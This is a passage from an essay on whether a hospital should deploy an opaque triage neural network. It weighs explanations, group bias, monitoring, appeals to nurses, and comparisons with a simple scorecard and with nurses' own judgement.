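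Explanations are worth trying as a way to find biases that nobody has thought of, but they are not reliable enough to depend on. Rudin describes a network that read X-rays partly by the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She writes that people would have noticed this with a readable model, or even an explained one. But in experiments with hidden tags on X-rays, explanation tools did not reliably reveal flaws that users had no reason to suspect. Testing the model at a hospital with different machines would be a useful additional check.

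The safeguards also have drawbacks. The department sees about 25 critically ill patients from group B each month. If an update opened a new gap of 8 percentage points, monitoring would take about three and a half months to distinguish it from chance. By then the network would have missed about seven more of these patients than it would have at group A's rate. The hospital should therefore run each major update silently before using it, and limit the first rollout to hours when a senior nurse can check every patient the network ranks low.

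An appeal has to work within minutes. A patient or relative should be able to ask a nurse to reassess, and the nurse should be able to raise the priority without justifying the departure from the score. The hospital should record these changes by patient group, because staff may be more willing to overrule the network for some patients than for others. It should also decide in advance how large a gap between groups would lead it to withdraw the network. The network will be hard to withdraw if nurses have lost the skill of sorting patients themselves, a danger that Durán and Jongsma mention.

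#### Compared with the scorecard

On these figures, the network finds 96 more critically ill patients a year than the scorecard but 12 fewer in group B. A difference of 12 patients in 300 may be due to chance. If the difference is real, the hospital has to choose between finding more patients overall and finding more in the group that nurses already miss most often, and it would still have to choose if the network's predictions were explained. Rudin's stricter rule would not forbid the network, because the scorecard does not perform as well overall.

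The scorecard has another advantage not shown in the table. A nurse who notices that a patient is confused can see that the scorecard ignores confusion and allow for it. With the network, the nurse cannot tell whether the score already reflects the confusion mentioned in the notes, and may count it twice or not at all. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats this kind of joint decision-making as one of two reasons why opacity matters in medicine. The other is whether a model will work in new settings. The hospital should therefore compare how well nurses do with each tool, since they could find more patients with a less accurate tool that they use well.

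If the network still performed better than the scorecard for both groups, using it under these safeguards would be defensible. If it performed better for group A but worse for group B, the hospital would do better to use the scorecard, or to mark a patient as urgent whenever either tool does and hire enough doctors to see the extra patients.

#### Compared with the nurses

Leaving the decision to nurses would avoid a new source of bias but keep an existing one. The nurses in this example miss 22 per cent of the critically ill patients in group B, and the hospital knows this only because it ran the trial. People may accept the nurses' errors more easily because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions. According to Young (2022) of the British Psychological Society, Bonezzi and colleagues use this overestimate to explain why people demand more transparency from algorithms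 than from humans.

Refusing an algorithm can also seriously harm disadvantaged groups. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* cites an estimate that better predictions could in principle let New York jail 42 per cent fewer defendants before trial without increasing crime. Black and Hispanic people, who make up nine in ten of those in jail, would benefit most. The estimate assumes that judges would follow the predictions, but a hospital cannot assume that its nurses would do so. The hospital should also test the nurses' decisions by group, whether or not it buys the network.
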